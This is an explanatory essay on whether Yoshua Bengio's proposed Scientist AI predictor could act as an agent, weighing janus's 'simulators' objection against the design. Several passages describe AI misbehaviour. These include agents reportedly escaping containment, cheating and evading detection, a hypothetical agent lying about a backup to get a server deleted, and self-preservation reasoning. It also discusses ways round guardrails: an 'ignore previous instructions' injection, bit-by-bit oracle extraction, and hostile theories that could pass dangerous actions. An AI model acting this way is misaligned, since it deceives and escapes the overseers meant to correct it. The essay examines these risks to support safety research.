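# Does an AI that predicts agents become an agent? The simulators objection to Yoshua Bengio's Scientist AI

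## Scientist AI: a predictor meant to have no goals

Scientist AI is a proposal for an artificial intelligence that explains and predicts the world without pursuing goals in it. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and a pioneer of modern AI, proposed it with colleagues in February 2025. LawZero, the non-profit he founded in Montreal later that year, is now trying to build it. Safety researchers expect much of the danger from advanced AI to come from systems that act to bring about outcomes. The proposal is appealing because a system that only estimates how likely things are would seem to have no outcome to act for.

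The simulators objection goes back to a 2022 essay by the pseudonymous writer janus. The world is full of people and, increasingly, AI agents. According to the objection, a predictor must run something like them inside itself to predict them well, and whatever it runs may act through its answers. The strength of the objection depends on exactly what the predictor does, and Bengio's group has changed its description of that since 2025.

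### What Bengio feared from agents

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) starts from the generalist agents that the leading AI companies are trying to build, which would plan and act on their own across almost every task a person can do. A system that pursues nearly any goal does better at it by continuing to run, so it tends to preserve itself even without malice or an instruction to do so. A capable enough agent then has reason to stop people from switching it off, to end its dependence on them and, in the extreme case, to get rid of them. While it is still weaker than people, its best course is to hide these intentions.

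Both of the usual training methods can lead there. Reinforcement learning rewards a system for results. Nobody knows how to write down a goal without loopholes, and even with a perfect goal, the system may learn a different one that produces the same behaviour during training. It may also seize control of the reward mechanism, and it would then have a lasting reason to stop anyone from taking that control back.

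Imitation has a different problem. A language model learns to continue text as many different people would, and people have goals. A prompt evokes a particular kind of person, and the model may write as someone with that person's goals would, even if the prompt doesn't mention them. Bengio and colleagues therefore already accept much of the simulators objection for language models, and they propose to avoid the problem by predicting something other than text.

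Bengio described more recent incidents in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026). He wrote that in the preceding months, AI agents had escaped their containment to cheat on assigned tasks, tried to evade detection, and coordinated towards goals that nobody had specified, such as launching cyberattacks.

### Theories and answers

The 2025 design has two parts. A world model generates theories, in the form of cause-and-effect statements that would explain the data. An inference machine answers questions with probabilities that it works out from those theories. Neither part commits to a single best theory. Given data $D$, each theory $T$ receives a weight by Bayes' rule:

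$$P(T \mid D) \propto P(D \mid T)\,P(T)$$

Here $P(D \mid T)$ measures how well the theory accounts for the data, and $P(T)$, the prior, is a starting assumption that favours simplicity: each extra bit needed to write a theory down halves its weight. The updated weights are the Bayesian posterior over theories. The probability of an answer $Y$ to a question $X$ is then an average:

$$P(Y \mid X, D) = \sum_T P(Y \mid X, T)\,P(T \mid D)$$

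Suppose two theories are equally simple and fit the data equally well. Under one, a new drug has a 60% chance of doing harm, and under the other it has none. Averaging the two theories gives a 30% chance. Ordinary training may instead produce a model that ignores one of the theories and outputs either 60% or 0%. Bengio and colleagues regard such overconfidence as a safety hazard in its own right.

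Nobody can carry out the sum over all possible theories, so a neural network has to approximate it. Bengio and his co-authors use the board game Go to show why this might be feasible. The rules of Go fit on a page of code, and although playing well takes a large network, the rules can generate as many practice games as the network needs. They expect the world to be similar, with theories that are short to state but take much more work to draw conclusions from, so that the world model could supply the inference machine with practice data. This is uncertain because, by their own account, researchers had tried the relevant methods only on theories of narrow domains, short enough for a small network to generate.

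### Agency as a matter of degree

Bengio and colleagues explain what would make such a system a non-agent by breaking agency into three "pillars". A system can have more or less of each.

- Affordances are the range of things a system can do to the world. A person with locked-in syndrome may be very intelligent and still have none.
- Goal-directedness is preferring one outcome in the world to another, all else being equal. A chess program prefers winning to losing. A classifier that simply learns accurate probabilities prefers nothing, but it acquires a preference if its makers arbitrarily count one class double.
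- Intelligence is the ability to acquire knowledge and to use it, which includes reasoning.

They claim that an AI needs all three to pose the dangers they describe. Scientist AI keeps the intelligence and restricts the other two. Its only action is to output a probability, and a perfectly trained system would have only one correct probability for each question, so it could not choose an answer for its effects. To prevent goals, they rely on training that never rewards effects in the world and on starting each query without memory of earlier ones, so that the system cannot carry a plan from one answer to the next. In 2025 they held that eliminating any one pillar would deal with most kinds of loss-of-control risk. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), an overview from LawZero, makes the weaker claim that this substantially reduces the risk.

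A critic pointed out a weakness in the definition, which is that whether a system counts as an agent can depend on what its outputs are called. The criticism appeared in a discussion of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* on LessWrong, an online forum where much of this argument has taken place. A network trained to grade chess moves by quality is a chess-playing agent if its outputs are called "moves" but not if they are called "classifications", even though the network is the same. A reply in that discussion focused instead on how outputs are selected. On this view, a powerful agent is worrying because it selects whatever outputs will cause a certain outcome, so its outputs change if the people reading them plan to respond differently. An ideal question-answering system, it argued, is different because its answers depend only on what is true.

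I think the better test is that a system is an agent if it produces its outputs because of the outcomes they bring about. The rest of the dispute depends on this test. By this test, the chess network is not an agent if it only learned to grade moves correctly, but anyone who plays its top-rated move every turn has built an agent around it.

### Why the system has to model agents

Bengio and colleagues propose three uses for Scientist AI. First, it could help researchers by proposing theories and estimating which experiment would best distinguish between them. People would run the experiment and add the result to the data. Second, it could serve as a guardrail for AI agents that people don't fully trust. When an agent proposes an action, Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action does harm under any plausible reading of the safety rules, and the action would be allowed only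 if the estimate is below a threshold. Third, it could assist research on how to safely build AI smarter than humans, which they think is particularly dangerous to give to agents.

Serving as a guardrail is the most demanding role for Scientist AI. A guardrail is of little use if it cannot predict what a deceptive AI will do, and its designers want it to be at least as capable as the system it checks. Scientist AI therefore has to model agents well, including dishonest ones. The dispute is about the claim that it can do so safely. In the words of the 2025 paper, the scientific modelling of agents "does not require the modeler themselves to be an agent".

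Fornasiere and colleagues support the claim by comparing it to physics. The laws of gravity predict where planets and apples will go without favoring any outcome, even when someone is lying under the tree. It seems right that a description of the world need not favor anything, but the comparison doesn't settle what a description contains once it is detailed enough to predict a person.

### Forecasts for a world without the forecaster

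Even a predictor without goals has effects, because people read its answers. An election forecast, for example, can change how people vote. Some predictions are self-fulfilling, meaning they come true because someone announced them. Suppose a trusted forecaster puts the chance of a run on a bank at 2%. Depositors stay calm, and the forecast looks accurate. If the forecaster had said 95%, depositors would have rushed to withdraw their money, and that forecast would have looked accurate too. Since either forecast would look accurate, something other than accuracy could determine which one the forecaster gives.

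The 2025 remedy was to ask the AI about a hypothetical world in which it does not exist, or in which someone deletes its answer unread. The answer changes nothing in that world, so the loop disappears. A second copy of the system can then judge whether releasing the answer in the real world would do harm, without altering the answer.

One complaint on LessWrong was that this makes the forecasts less accurate, because people would use them, yet they would describe a world in which nobody had them. They would also leave out the system's other effects, such as its use of electricity and chips and the other work its scientists would have done. How much this matters surely depends on the question. Who reads a forecast has no effect on whether a molecule binds to a protein, but it may greatly affect a share price if many people in the market read it. Bengio and colleagues also point out that if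 the imagined world contradicts the training data, its probability is zero, so the conditional probability becomes zero divided by zero and any answer counts as correct.

By 2026 the group had reworked the question. Fornasiere and colleagues describe asking, during training, how likely an event would be if the system were to output the number $q$, for many different values of $q$. The system then forecasts the effects of its own answers and no longer has to assume them away. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, turn this into a condition on any answer that the system releases:

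$$q = Q(y \mid x, \mathrm{do}(\widetilde{Q}(y \mid x) = q))$$

$Q$ is the prediction for statement $y$ in context $x$, $\widetilde{Q}$ is the number actually released, and "do" marks the release as an intervention in the world. The released number should equal the prediction that accounts for the effects of releasing it. In the bank example, both 2% and 95% could meet this condition, and ordinary program code, whose criteria people can inspect, then chooses between them. This answers the complaint about accuracy in principle, but it depends on the system judging such hypothetical releases correctly, which Fornasiere and colleagues call an open problem.

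### The Predictor

The $Q$ in that condition is the core of the 2026 design. Bengio's group calls it the Predictor. It takes a statement and a context and returns a probability that the statement is true. Its target is the Bayesian posterior on a fixed dataset $D_n$,

$$P_n(y \mid x) = P_0(y \mid x, D_n),$$

where $P_0$ is the prior. The dataset is fixed in the sense that nothing the Predictor causes after its release feeds back into the training run that produced it, a restriction that belongs to what the group calls consequence-invariant training. Bengio and colleagues call the posterior "honest" because the prior and the data settle its answers and the effects of those answers do not. It can still be wrong, if the data are thin or the prior is bad.

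One example of a statement is "It rains in Montreal on January 1st, 2030". LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* shows the Predictor answering a nearly identical query with only a probability, 0.05. A language model given the same words also computes probabilities, but they are probabilities of what text comes next. It then writes a sample of what somebody might have written there, such as a forecaster's caveat or the second line of a short story. It also learns to continue text as a liar would. The Predictor's answer is not meant to imitate anyone in this way. To keep it from doing so, LawZero plans to rewrite the training text so that "X" becomes "source S said X" unless someone measured, computed or proved X. It calls this step epistemic contextualization.

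A language model and the Predictor are contrasted in what they output and what training pushes them towards, not in how much they must represent. Bengio and colleagues argue that one could in principle recover a language model's next-word probabilities from a good Predictor by asking how likely a text with a given beginning is to continue with a given word. If they are right, a good Predictor has to capture everything about people that a language model must capture to finish their sentences.

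The design also still generates text. A component called the Explainer generates statements that may be relevant to a question, such as a proof sketch for a mathematical conjecture, and the Predictor assigns them probabilities and averages over them. Fornasiere and colleagues, who call the two components a generator and an estimator, allow the generator to produce misleading or self-serving arguments as long as the estimator evaluates them neutrally. Safety therefore depends almost entirely on the Predictor.

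### Agents on top, and the state of the project

The scaffold is ordinary program code around these components that sends queries to the Predictor and controls what happens to the answers. In a toy example from LawZero, a user asks whether certain steps would yield at least five grams of a deadly toxin, and the Predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would. Before releasing that figure, the scaffold has the Predictor estimate the risk of releasing it. The Predictor gives a 30% chance of serious harm, so the scaffold withholds the prediction from the user.

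A scaffold can also act. Bengio and colleagues want this outer code, which people can audit, to supply any agency that a system needs. The scaffold might, for instance, query an untrusted agent and have the Predictor check its proposals. The resulting system may well be an agent even if the Predictor is not. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues had already warned that anyone could turn Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do and feeding back the results. They also suggested that a deliberately converted Scientist AI, with guardrails, might be a good starting point for safer agents. The 2026 safety argument covers only the Predictor and excludes agents built on top of it.

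Much of this is still a plan. Bengio and colleagues list requirements for rewriting the training data but give no finished algorithm. They also leave some central premises to future tests, including the assumption that the Predictor will interpret plain factual statements as people intend them. Their design rules out starting from an existing language model, so LawZero has to train the Predictor from scratch. In July 2026 LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing resources from the chipmaker NVIDIA. LawZero described the donation as essential for training and evaluating core components at scale. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, a Canadian magazine piece from November 2026, reports that LawZero started with $40 million from philanthropic backers and plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. These products will first be used as a guardrail for other companies' AI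 systems.

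## The objection: predicting an agent means running one

Janus published "Simulators" in September 2022, shortly before ChatGPT came out. The essay is about language models that have learned only to predict the next word of existing texts, before the further training that turns them into assistants. Janus called any such model "GPT", and argued that it did not fit the types into which safety researchers had mostly sorted AI, such as agents, which act to achieve a goal; oracles, which try to answer questions correctly; and tools, which do a particular job.

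GPT's training never rewarded it for anything its text caused. It can look like an agent when it writes as a character who schemes and persuades, but with a different prompt it would write just as readily as that character's enemy. Scott Alexander, summarising the essay on his blog Astral Codex Ten, contrasts GPT with a person who has to predict the text of a manuscript as accurately as possible. That person might phone the librarian at Oxford and ask what is in it, which GPT doesn't try even if it can describe how phone calls work.

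GPT wasn't an oracle either, because a false sentence is the right prediction whenever the likely author would have written it. One user got a poor answer to a question, then asked how a super-smart AI would answer it and got a good one. The model contained the same information both times, but the second prompt gave it a different kind of text to continue. People also used GPT as a tool for many jobs, but it wasn't trained for any particular one.

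### Simulator and simulacrum

Janus proposed a new type of AI, the simulator. A program draws one word according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the result. Repeating this many times turns single predictions into a process that unfolds over time, such as a conversation in which each character reacts to what the others have said.

Janus compared the model to a law of physics, and LawZero's overview later made the same comparison for Scientist AI. A law of physics determines what happens next in any situation, whether it involves a person, that person's rival or a rock. Janus called the things generated by such a process simulacra. When a student fails an exam, we attribute the lack of knowledge to the student, not to the laws of physics, even though those laws governed every movement of the pen. Likewise, a goal that appears in generated text belongs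 to a simulacrum, and the simulator doesn't necessarily share it.

Both sides of the dispute over Scientist AI can use this distinction. Its defenders can point out that the simulator has no stake in what it simulates. Janus argued that training on prediction gives a model no reason to seek power, since training scores each output directly, not by its consequences. Critics can point to what janus called the prediction orthogonality thesis: a model whose only objective is prediction can simulate agents with any goals, at any skill level its own capabilities allow. The simulated agents could therefore be dangerous even if the simulator has no goals, just as people can be dangerous even though the laws of physics have no goals.

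### The argument in four premises

The objection to Scientist AI runs as follows.

1. To predict an agent accurately, a predictor must compute what the agent would choose.
2. That computation is itself an agent-like process.
3. The process can shape the predictor's outputs.
4. The outputs affect the world.

The conclusion is that the predictor can act as an agent.

No single critic has made this whole argument against Scientist AI, and the version above combines claims from several people. The idea of agents running inside a predictor comes from Janus. Alexander imagines a user who asks a model for the best way to obtain paperclips. If the model takes "best" literally, it may have to simulate an AI that cares only about paperclips, and Alexander leaves open whether that AI could cause harm from inside the model. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) write in *Conditioning Predictive Models*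 that a pure predictor would never turn the world into a supercomputer to improve its predictions, unless it is predicting an agent that would.

In the LessWrong discussion of the 2025 paper by Bengio and colleagues, one critic argued that any system that learns to predict agents over long periods will learn how agents can reach their goals. The critic also thought it would be easy to build an agent by accident once a predictor's answers regularly affect the world. Another participant doubted that a world model could be kept separate from an agent in practice, arguing that reasoning well about the world already requires thinking like an agent.

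Bengio and colleagues accept that outputs affect the world. They mainly dispute the step from modelling an agent to being one.

### Predicting a chess player

Chess is a convenient test of premise 1 because the players' goal is clear and correct predictions are easy to count. One obvious way to predict a strong player's next move is to learn statistically from past games what such players tend to do in similar positions. Another is to search through moves and replies for the best move and predict that the player will play it.

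Search alone predicts people badly. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) tested versions of the chess engine Stockfish that could look only a limited number of moves ahead. Every version, even the weak ones, predicted strong players better than weak players. Limiting an engine's search makes it play worse, but not like a weaker person.

Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, combined the two methods. They started from Maia, a set of networks that imitate human players without searching. Each network had learned from about 10 million online games between players of similar rating. Before each prediction, they added 50 rounds of search. At every position $s$ in its imagined game, the search tries the move $a$ with the highest value of

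$$Q(s,a) + c\,\tau(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{N(s,a)+1}$$

Here $Q$ is the search's current estimate of how well the move will turn out for the player, $\tau$ is the imitation network's probability that a person would play it, and $N$ is the number of times the search has tried a move. Raising $c$ gives more weight to human habits and less to winning. They ran the same test on professional games of Go. The table gives the share of human moves predicted correctly.

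| Players | Network alone | Best setting with search | Search with $c = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, rated 1100 | 51.1% | 51.3% | 47.4% |
| Chess, rated 1500 | 52.4% | 52.9% | 50.1% |
| Chess, rated 1900 | 53.2% | 54.3% | 52.4% |
| Go professionals | 57.8% | 58.5% | 57.1% |

In chess, search improved predictions more for stronger players, which fits the idea that they plan more deeply. The gains were small, however, and with too much search ($c$ at 0.5), the program predicted worse than the network alone in every row, because it found moves that people don't play.

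These percentages understate what the network lacks. Jacob and colleagues note that the strongest Maia plays hundreds of rating points below the players it imitates, except in the fastest games, where people have little time to plan either. It is probably weaker because it misses the few moves that take calculation, and those moves decide games.

Better statistics can replace some of the search. In *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024), a newer network called Allie predicted 55.7% of human moves without search and 55.9% with it, against 51.6% for Maia. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) describes networks that play at up to human master strength with almost no search, although their ratings come from fast online games and nobody has tested them at slow, classical time controls. These networks learned by imitating a slower teacher that did search, so much of the planning happened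 before they played.

A shortcut of this kind can fail in odd ways. *Skepticism About DeepMind's "Grandmaster-Level" Chess Without Search* describes one such network, which sorts moves into 128 bins by the chance of winning. When it is far ahead, many moves land in the same bin, so it can switch between winning lines without ever giving checkmate.

Premise 1 is therefore too strong as a general rule. A shortcut is enough when the situation resembles past ones, when the agent acts mostly from habit, or when a rough prediction will do. For example, we can predict that Stockfish will beat a beginner without calculating any moves. A shortcut is least likely to be enough when the situation is new, the agent is very capable, and we need to predict exactly what it will do. A program that predicted every move of the world chess champion could play as well as the champion by following its own predictions,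 so it would have to contain that skill in some form.

The Predictor can also express uncertainty, because it returns probabilities. If it can't work out which of four moves is best, it can give each of them 25%. Bengio and colleagues plan to handle such limits by adding safety margins and withholding answers when uncertainty is large. This is honest, but it makes the Predictor less useful as a guardrail. A guardrail that becomes uncertain whenever a clever AI proposes something unfamiliar will either block a lot of useful work or allow some harm. To avoid both, it would have to plan about as well as that AI, at least in the cases that matter most.

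### Planning for a goal without having it

Premise 2, that the computation is "agent-like", could mean several things. The predictor might contain a description of a goal, such as that White wants to win. It might run a computation that plans for the goal, exploring moves and preferring those that help White. Or it might select its own outputs to make White win. A predictor could do the second without the third, just as a detective can plan how a burglar would get into a house without breaking in.

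The program that Jacob and colleagues built contains a description of a goal and plans how to reach it. But its outputs are forecasts, and the researchers judged them by whether they matched the move a person had played. At the lowest $c$, pursuing the win harder made the forecasts worse, and that counted against the setting. Nothing in the program would bias a forecast to help White if Black were reading it. The forecaster does not produce its outputs because of what they bring about, so by that test it is not an agent.

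The program does plan, though. With some settings, it predicted people better than the original network did and beat that network in more than 90% of games. Within the imagined game, its search chooses moves for their results. A long and detailed simulation of a person would do this much more. Premise 2 is true if it means that predictors sometimes have to run planning computations. But the objection also needs premise 3 to establish that the whole predictor selects its answers to serve the goal of that planning.

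A dispute on LessWrong bears on how closely the computation must resemble the agent. One participant held that language models predict and don't simulate, using the example of hash functions, which scramble a text in a way that is easy to compute but hard to reverse. Suppose the training data contain many weak hashes, each followed by the original text. A good predictor would learn to reverse the hash, which is harder than computing it. The source of the data never did this, because it started with the text, computed the hash, and put the hash first.

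An opponent replied that with a strong hash, current models would fail to learn the reversal and fall back on easier, simulator-like methods. Researchers could vary the strength of the hash to measure which description fits better, but this was only a proposal. WillPetillo, Herrington and colleagues (2025) favour the simulator view but concede in *Lenses, Metaphors, and Meaning* that it still lacks small predictions that an experiment could check.

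The hash example has both a good and a bad implication for Scientist AI. If a predictor can use methods unlike those of its source, it may predict a schemer without running anything like one. But its abilities may then also exceed those of everyone it learned from, and looking for human-like characters inside it would not be enough to find out what it can do.

### Characters in language models

Representing characters helps a model predict text. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the traits, values and style that persist across one speaker's texts. Because these persist, a model that infers them can better predict the speaker's next text.

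The outputs of language models fit this picture. *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (2026) analysed 145,090 posts and comments by AI agents with assigned personas. For the 43 personas with enough text, a classifier identified the right one 32.6% of the time, compared with 2.3% for random guessing. This shows that models keep characters distinct in their writing, but not what kind of computation produces them.

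In *The Persona Selection Model*, Anthropic researchers Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that a language model first learns to simulate many characters, and that later training refines one of them, the Assistant, the character users talk to. Part of their evidence comes from models that were trained to write insecure code for unsuspecting users and went on to express a wish to harm people. Training on the same code had no such broad effect when the prompts explicitly asked for insecure code. This makes sense if the model is inferring what sort of person would write the code. They also cite work on GPT-4o that found an internal "toxic persona" feature behind such behaviour. The feature also responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text.

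*The Assistant Axis* (2026) mapped how several open models internally represent many characters and found that the main direction of variation separates the Assistant from the other characters. According to Marks and colleagues, the same direction exists in these models before they are trained as assistants, and at that stage it seems to represent helpful, professional people.

Their coin-flip experiment is the most relevant to the dispute about predictors. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a text in which a user promises one task if a coin lands heads and another if it lands tails. One task was among those the model prefers and the other among those it most dislikes, such as helping to poison a city's water supply. The text broke off just before the result, still in the user's voice, so the model only had to predict how the coin landed. In one case it gave the outcome leading to the preferred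 task a probability of 88% and the other 1%. The skew persisted across 50 versions that varied the tasks and swapped heads and tails. Before its training as an assistant, the model typically stayed near 50%.

Marks and colleagues leave the explanation open. On the "shoggoth" view, the network has goals of its own and only plays the Assistant. On the "operating system" view, the network is a neutral engine and all the agency belongs to the characters, though the Assistant's traits may also appear in other text. On the intermediate "router" view, a simple mechanism may pick characters to serve some aim, such as keeping users engaged, even if none of the characters has that aim.

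### How much of this carries over to the Predictor

The evidence about characters only partly applies to Scientist AI. A language model's text is fed back to it as input, so a character can persist for pages and follow through on a plan, whereas the Predictor returns a number and starts each query afresh. The coin-flip skew also appeared only after training that rewards an assistant's behaviour, which the Predictor would not have. The lack of skew in the original model is therefore encouraging for Bengio's group. But the skew affected a probability, so answering in probabilities does not by itself prevent it.

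The training data would differ too. Whenever the data record that an author wrote X, the design requires the system to consider "X is true" as one possible explanation. If forty newspapers report a flood, a real flood explains the reports more simply than forty separate habits of writing about floods. Bengio and colleagues therefore expect the system to favor factual explanations over imitation, but they treat this as an assumption that experiments must confirm. Some newspapers may also be lying or copying, so the Predictor still has to model the people who write them.

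### Forecasts of a world with powerful AIs

A predictor may also have to model agents that nobody asked about. Hubinger and colleagues compare a language model's training data to the view from a camera. To predict what the camera will show next, a model has to represent things outside the frame, since they may move into view. They find it implausible that a capable model simulates only the author of a text, because what people write depends on what is happening around them.

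This becomes dangerous when the surroundings include other AIs. Suppose a user wants help with AI safety and asks the model to continue a research article dated 2030. By then an AI might be the most likely author of such an article, and it might have bad intentions. An accurate model would then write what that AI would write, and the user might not notice. Hubinger and colleagues saw a harmless version of this when GPT-3.5 wrote an article about the future of AI whose last line credited "an AI writer".

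Asking about the present doesn't reliably help. A complete solution to AI safety is so unlikely to appear today that the model may predict a strange origin for it, such as a hidden superintelligence that has tricked everyone. Even so, Hubinger and colleagues consider careful prompting of predictive models the safest known way to get human-level and slightly superhuman work out of systems like language models. They propose steering the model towards predicting people rather than malign AIs.

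The Predictor would have an advantage over their model because it is supposed to accept statements of fact as assumptions, while their model can only assume that certain observations occur. For example, a user can have their model assume that a camera shows a diamond in a vault, but not that the diamond is there. The camera could show the same thing if a thief had put a picture in front of the lens. If asked whether a proof is valid, the Predictor would not need to predict who might publish the proof, so its answer would not be a prediction of what a malign author would write.

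Malign AIs would still figure in the Predictor's forecasts. To predict whether a country's power grid will be running in 2035, it has to estimate what the AIs of 2035 will do. If some of them plan better than any person, the Predictor must either work out their plans or give a probability that reflects its uncertainty about them.

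## Can a modelled agent act through the predictor's answers?

A predictor that has worked out a schemer's plan contains that plan in some form. Premise 3 also requires the plan to change the predictor's answers in ways that serve the schemer. With a language model this happens easily, because a user can ask for the schemer's next words and get them. Bengio's group tries to prevent this by changing both what the training data record and what people ask.

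### A lie as evidence

Suppose an AI agent manages a company's servers and, for its own reasons, wants an old server deleted. It writes to its supervisor, "The backup finished," although the backup failed. A language model trained on this message learns to write messages like it.

Epistemic contextualization turns the message into a record that the agent wrote those words to the supervisor at a certain time. The record, which Bengio and colleagues call a communication act, is true even though the message is false.

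The message's claim, "The backup finished", then becomes a latent statement, one whose truth nobody has recorded. It is one possible explanation of the message, and others include "The agent wants the server deleted". The Predictor gives each explanation a probability, and training adjusts these probabilities so that together they account for the data.

The supervisor can now ask two different questions. One is whether the agent will say that the backup finished. The other is whether it did finish. The Predictor needs a model of the agent for both, but in the second case the model only determines how much the message counts as evidence. Write $X$ for "The backup finished" and $m$ for the message. Bayes' rule gives the odds:

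$$\frac{P(X \mid m)}{P(\neg X \mid m)} = \frac{P(m \mid X)}{P(m \mid \neg X)} \times \frac{P(X)}{P(\neg X)}$$

If 80% of such backups finish, the odds start at 4 to 1. An honest agent might report success 99% of the time after a good backup and 1% of the time after a failed one. Its message would multiply the odds by 99, raising the probability that the backup finished to 99.7%. A schemer who wants the server gone reports success 99% of the time in either case, so its message leaves the probability at 80%. If a disk reading then comes in that is 20 times as likely after a failed backup as after a good one, the probability drops to 17%. The chance that the schemer will claim success remains 99%.

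In this calculation, the schemer's goal is only a reason to discount what the schemer says. The better the Predictor models the schemer, the less the schemer's words can change the answer. Premise 3 requires the opposite.

The same step offers some protection against instructions hidden in text. If a document contains the words "ignore previous instructions", the Predictor receives a record that somebody wrote them. Bengio and colleagues expect only partial protection, since an attacker might corrupt the training data on a large scale or fool the program that rewrites the text.

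A real schemer can also plant evidence. Contextualization solves the problem for testimony but not for instrument readings. If the agent fakes the disk reading and the reading goes into the data as a measurement, the Predictor will treat the fake as fact. The model that Hubinger and colleagues describe has the same limit, since its camera records the same image for a diamond and a picture of one.

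### Whether "X" comes to mean X

The reply also assumes that the Predictor estimates whether "The backup finished" is true of the disk. It might instead learn to estimate what a well-informed person would say about the backup. The two estimates would usually agree, so ordinary data would rarely reveal which one the Predictor had learned.

Bengio and colleagues answer with an argument from compression. The same claim turns up in paraphrases, translations, denials and measurements, and its plain meaning explains all of these. A deviant meaning would need extra description, which it would have to make up for by explaining the data better. They treat this as a premise to test. One proposed test gives the Predictor the same claim as a fact and as something a source said, and checks that the answers differ where they should. Others check whether an answer stays the same under translation or rewording.

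Statements about backups are easy to check, because someone can inspect the disk, but statements about intentions are harder. Bengio and colleagues class agents' intentions, thoughts and beliefs as unobservable, so no measurement in the training data can directly correct the Predictor about whether somebody meant to deceive. The Predictor has to generalize to such statements from ones that people can check. A guardrail can avoid part of this difficulty by using predictions about outcomes, such as whether data will be lost, instead of motives.

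### Getting the language model back

Bengio and colleagues claim that one can recover next-word probabilities from a good Predictor. The first counter-reply is that, if so, a short program can use those probabilities to write text one word at a time, as with a language model.

This is slow but feasible. If each yes-or-no question halves the candidates, about 17 questions are enough to pick one word piece from a vocabulary of 100,000, so a 300-piece email would take roughly 5,100 queries. The Predictor keeps no memory between queries, but the program passes the growing text along as context. The program has turned the Predictor into a simulator, and the schemer who writes the email is a simulacrum. Fornasiere and colleagues acknowledge that sampling text in this way often produces agentic behaviour through imitation, "because humans are agents".

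Some critics object that any model trained on human writing can play a malicious character. If the claim about next-word prediction is correct, these critics are right about the Predictor's abilities. Rewriting the data adds information about who said what without removing any about how swindlers write. Bengio and colleagues argue for the claim but don't test it, and they call it a requirement that any working version should meet.

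Somebody outside the Predictor still has to choose to run the character. By itself this is weak reassurance, because the same is true of language models, and people make that choice all the time because they want text. The Predictor differs in that its most useful answers don't require sampling words. The supervisor who wants to know about the backup gets the figure of 17% without anyone having to generate the schemer's words. On this claim, then, the Predictor is safe from simulacra in its intended use, but a few lines of code can end that safety.

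LawZero could restrict the queries. Fornasiere and colleagues are optimistic that two rules may be enough for a public version: users may ask only in the form reserved for facts, and they may not ask how agents would behave. The first rule alone would not block the method, because "the agent's next word will be 'finished'" is a statement of fact about the future. The second rule would, but a guardrail has to ask how agents will behave, so LawZero's own scaffold would need an exemption.

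Some dangerous questions don't mention an agent. A forum commenter, spenser n, imagines a bad actor who wants a program for taking over the world and has access only to an oracle that answers yes or no. The bad actor asks whether the program's first bit is 1, then asks about the second bit, and so on until the program is complete. A filter that scores the harm of each answer may give a single bit a very low score. Bengio and colleagues recognise that individually acceptable answers could add up to something harmful. They suggest remedies such as a fixed limit on the total risk of a series of answers, but leave the details to later work.

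### Slanted explanations

A modelled character might also have some influence through the Explainer, which writes statements for the Predictor to judge. As the group allows the Explainer to be misleading, one might worry that it could argue like a lawyer and select only the considerations that favour one side. With exact probabilities this would achieve nothing. For any statement $z$ that the Explainer picks,

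$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_{z} P(y \mid x, z)\,P(z \mid x),$$

where the sum covers both possibilities, that $z$ is true and that it is false. The left side doesn't mention $z$, so the result is the same whichever statement the Explainer chose.

A trained network satisfies this equation only roughly. It might estimate an action's risk at 35% when it reasons through one statement and at 10% when it reasons through another. An Explainer that tends to pick statements of the second kind would lower the estimate, even if the Predictor judged each statement without bias. Training penalises such inconsistencies, so slanted arguments should shift the estimate less as the Predictor improves, though experiments are needed to show how much less.

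### Schemers inside a theory

In all these cases, the Predictor models the schemer as part of the world. In 2016, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano described a stranger case, in which the schemer is part of a theory that the predictor uses to explain its data. His argument concerns the universal prior, which treats every computer program as a possible explanation and, like Scientist AI's prior, favours short ones.

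Some short programs describe simple laws of physics under which intelligent beings could evolve. Such beings might work out that somebody elsewhere uses the universal prior to make important decisions. They could then make some easily located part of their universe display exactly the data that decision-maker has seen so far. Their universe would then be a theory that fits the data perfectly. Once that theory had gained enough weight, the beings could change the display at a critical moment and give the decision-maker a false prediction.

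Critics dispute whether such a theory could ever gain enough weight. The beings must choose one predictor to attack and one place to put their display, and specifying each choice makes the theory longer. Christiano answered that an honest theory needs similar added length, because it must also specify where in its universe the data appear, and that the beings can concentrate on predictors whose decisions matter. Another objection is that no real network could simulate a whole universe. It might still reason about what the inhabitants would do, much as people can reason about evolution without re-running it.

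The argument bears on Scientist AI because Bengio and colleagues also allow theories written as programs of any length. A problem of this kind would therefore be in the honest posterior itself, and more training would bring the Predictor closer to that posterior.

A hostile theory needs a large weight to get a dangerous action past the guardrail. Suppose ordinary theories put the chance that an action does serious harm at 40%, and the guardrail blocks anything above 5%. If a hostile theory with weight $w$ assigns a chance of zero, the average is $(1-w) \times 40\%$. This falls below 5% only when $w$ exceeds 87.5%, more than seven times the combined weight of the ordinary theories. Raising a false alarm takes much less weight. If the action is really harmless, a hostile theory with a weight of just over 5% can get it blocked by predicting certain harm. Averaging over theories therefore protects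 well against false reassurance as long as hostile theories remain a minority.

A theory with little weight can gain much more on a particular query, because the context of the question also counts as evidence. A theory that starts with a weight of 0.1% would reach 87.5% if the context were about 7,000 times more likely under it than under its rivals. Someone who writes part of the context, such as the agent under inspection, may have some control over that ratio.

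Bengio and colleagues reply that the posterior "may contain latent models of malicious agents without being one", because updating on data gives it no objective about its own answers. They are right, but if a theory that models a malicious agent held most of the posterior's weight, the answers would serve that agent even though the averaging itself had no aim.

They also offer two safeguards in case such a theory came to dominate. First, people could detect it by asking the Predictor how it explains the data. Second, a theory that truly describes a malicious agent also predicts the harm that agent will do, which raises the estimated risk and makes the guardrail more cautious.

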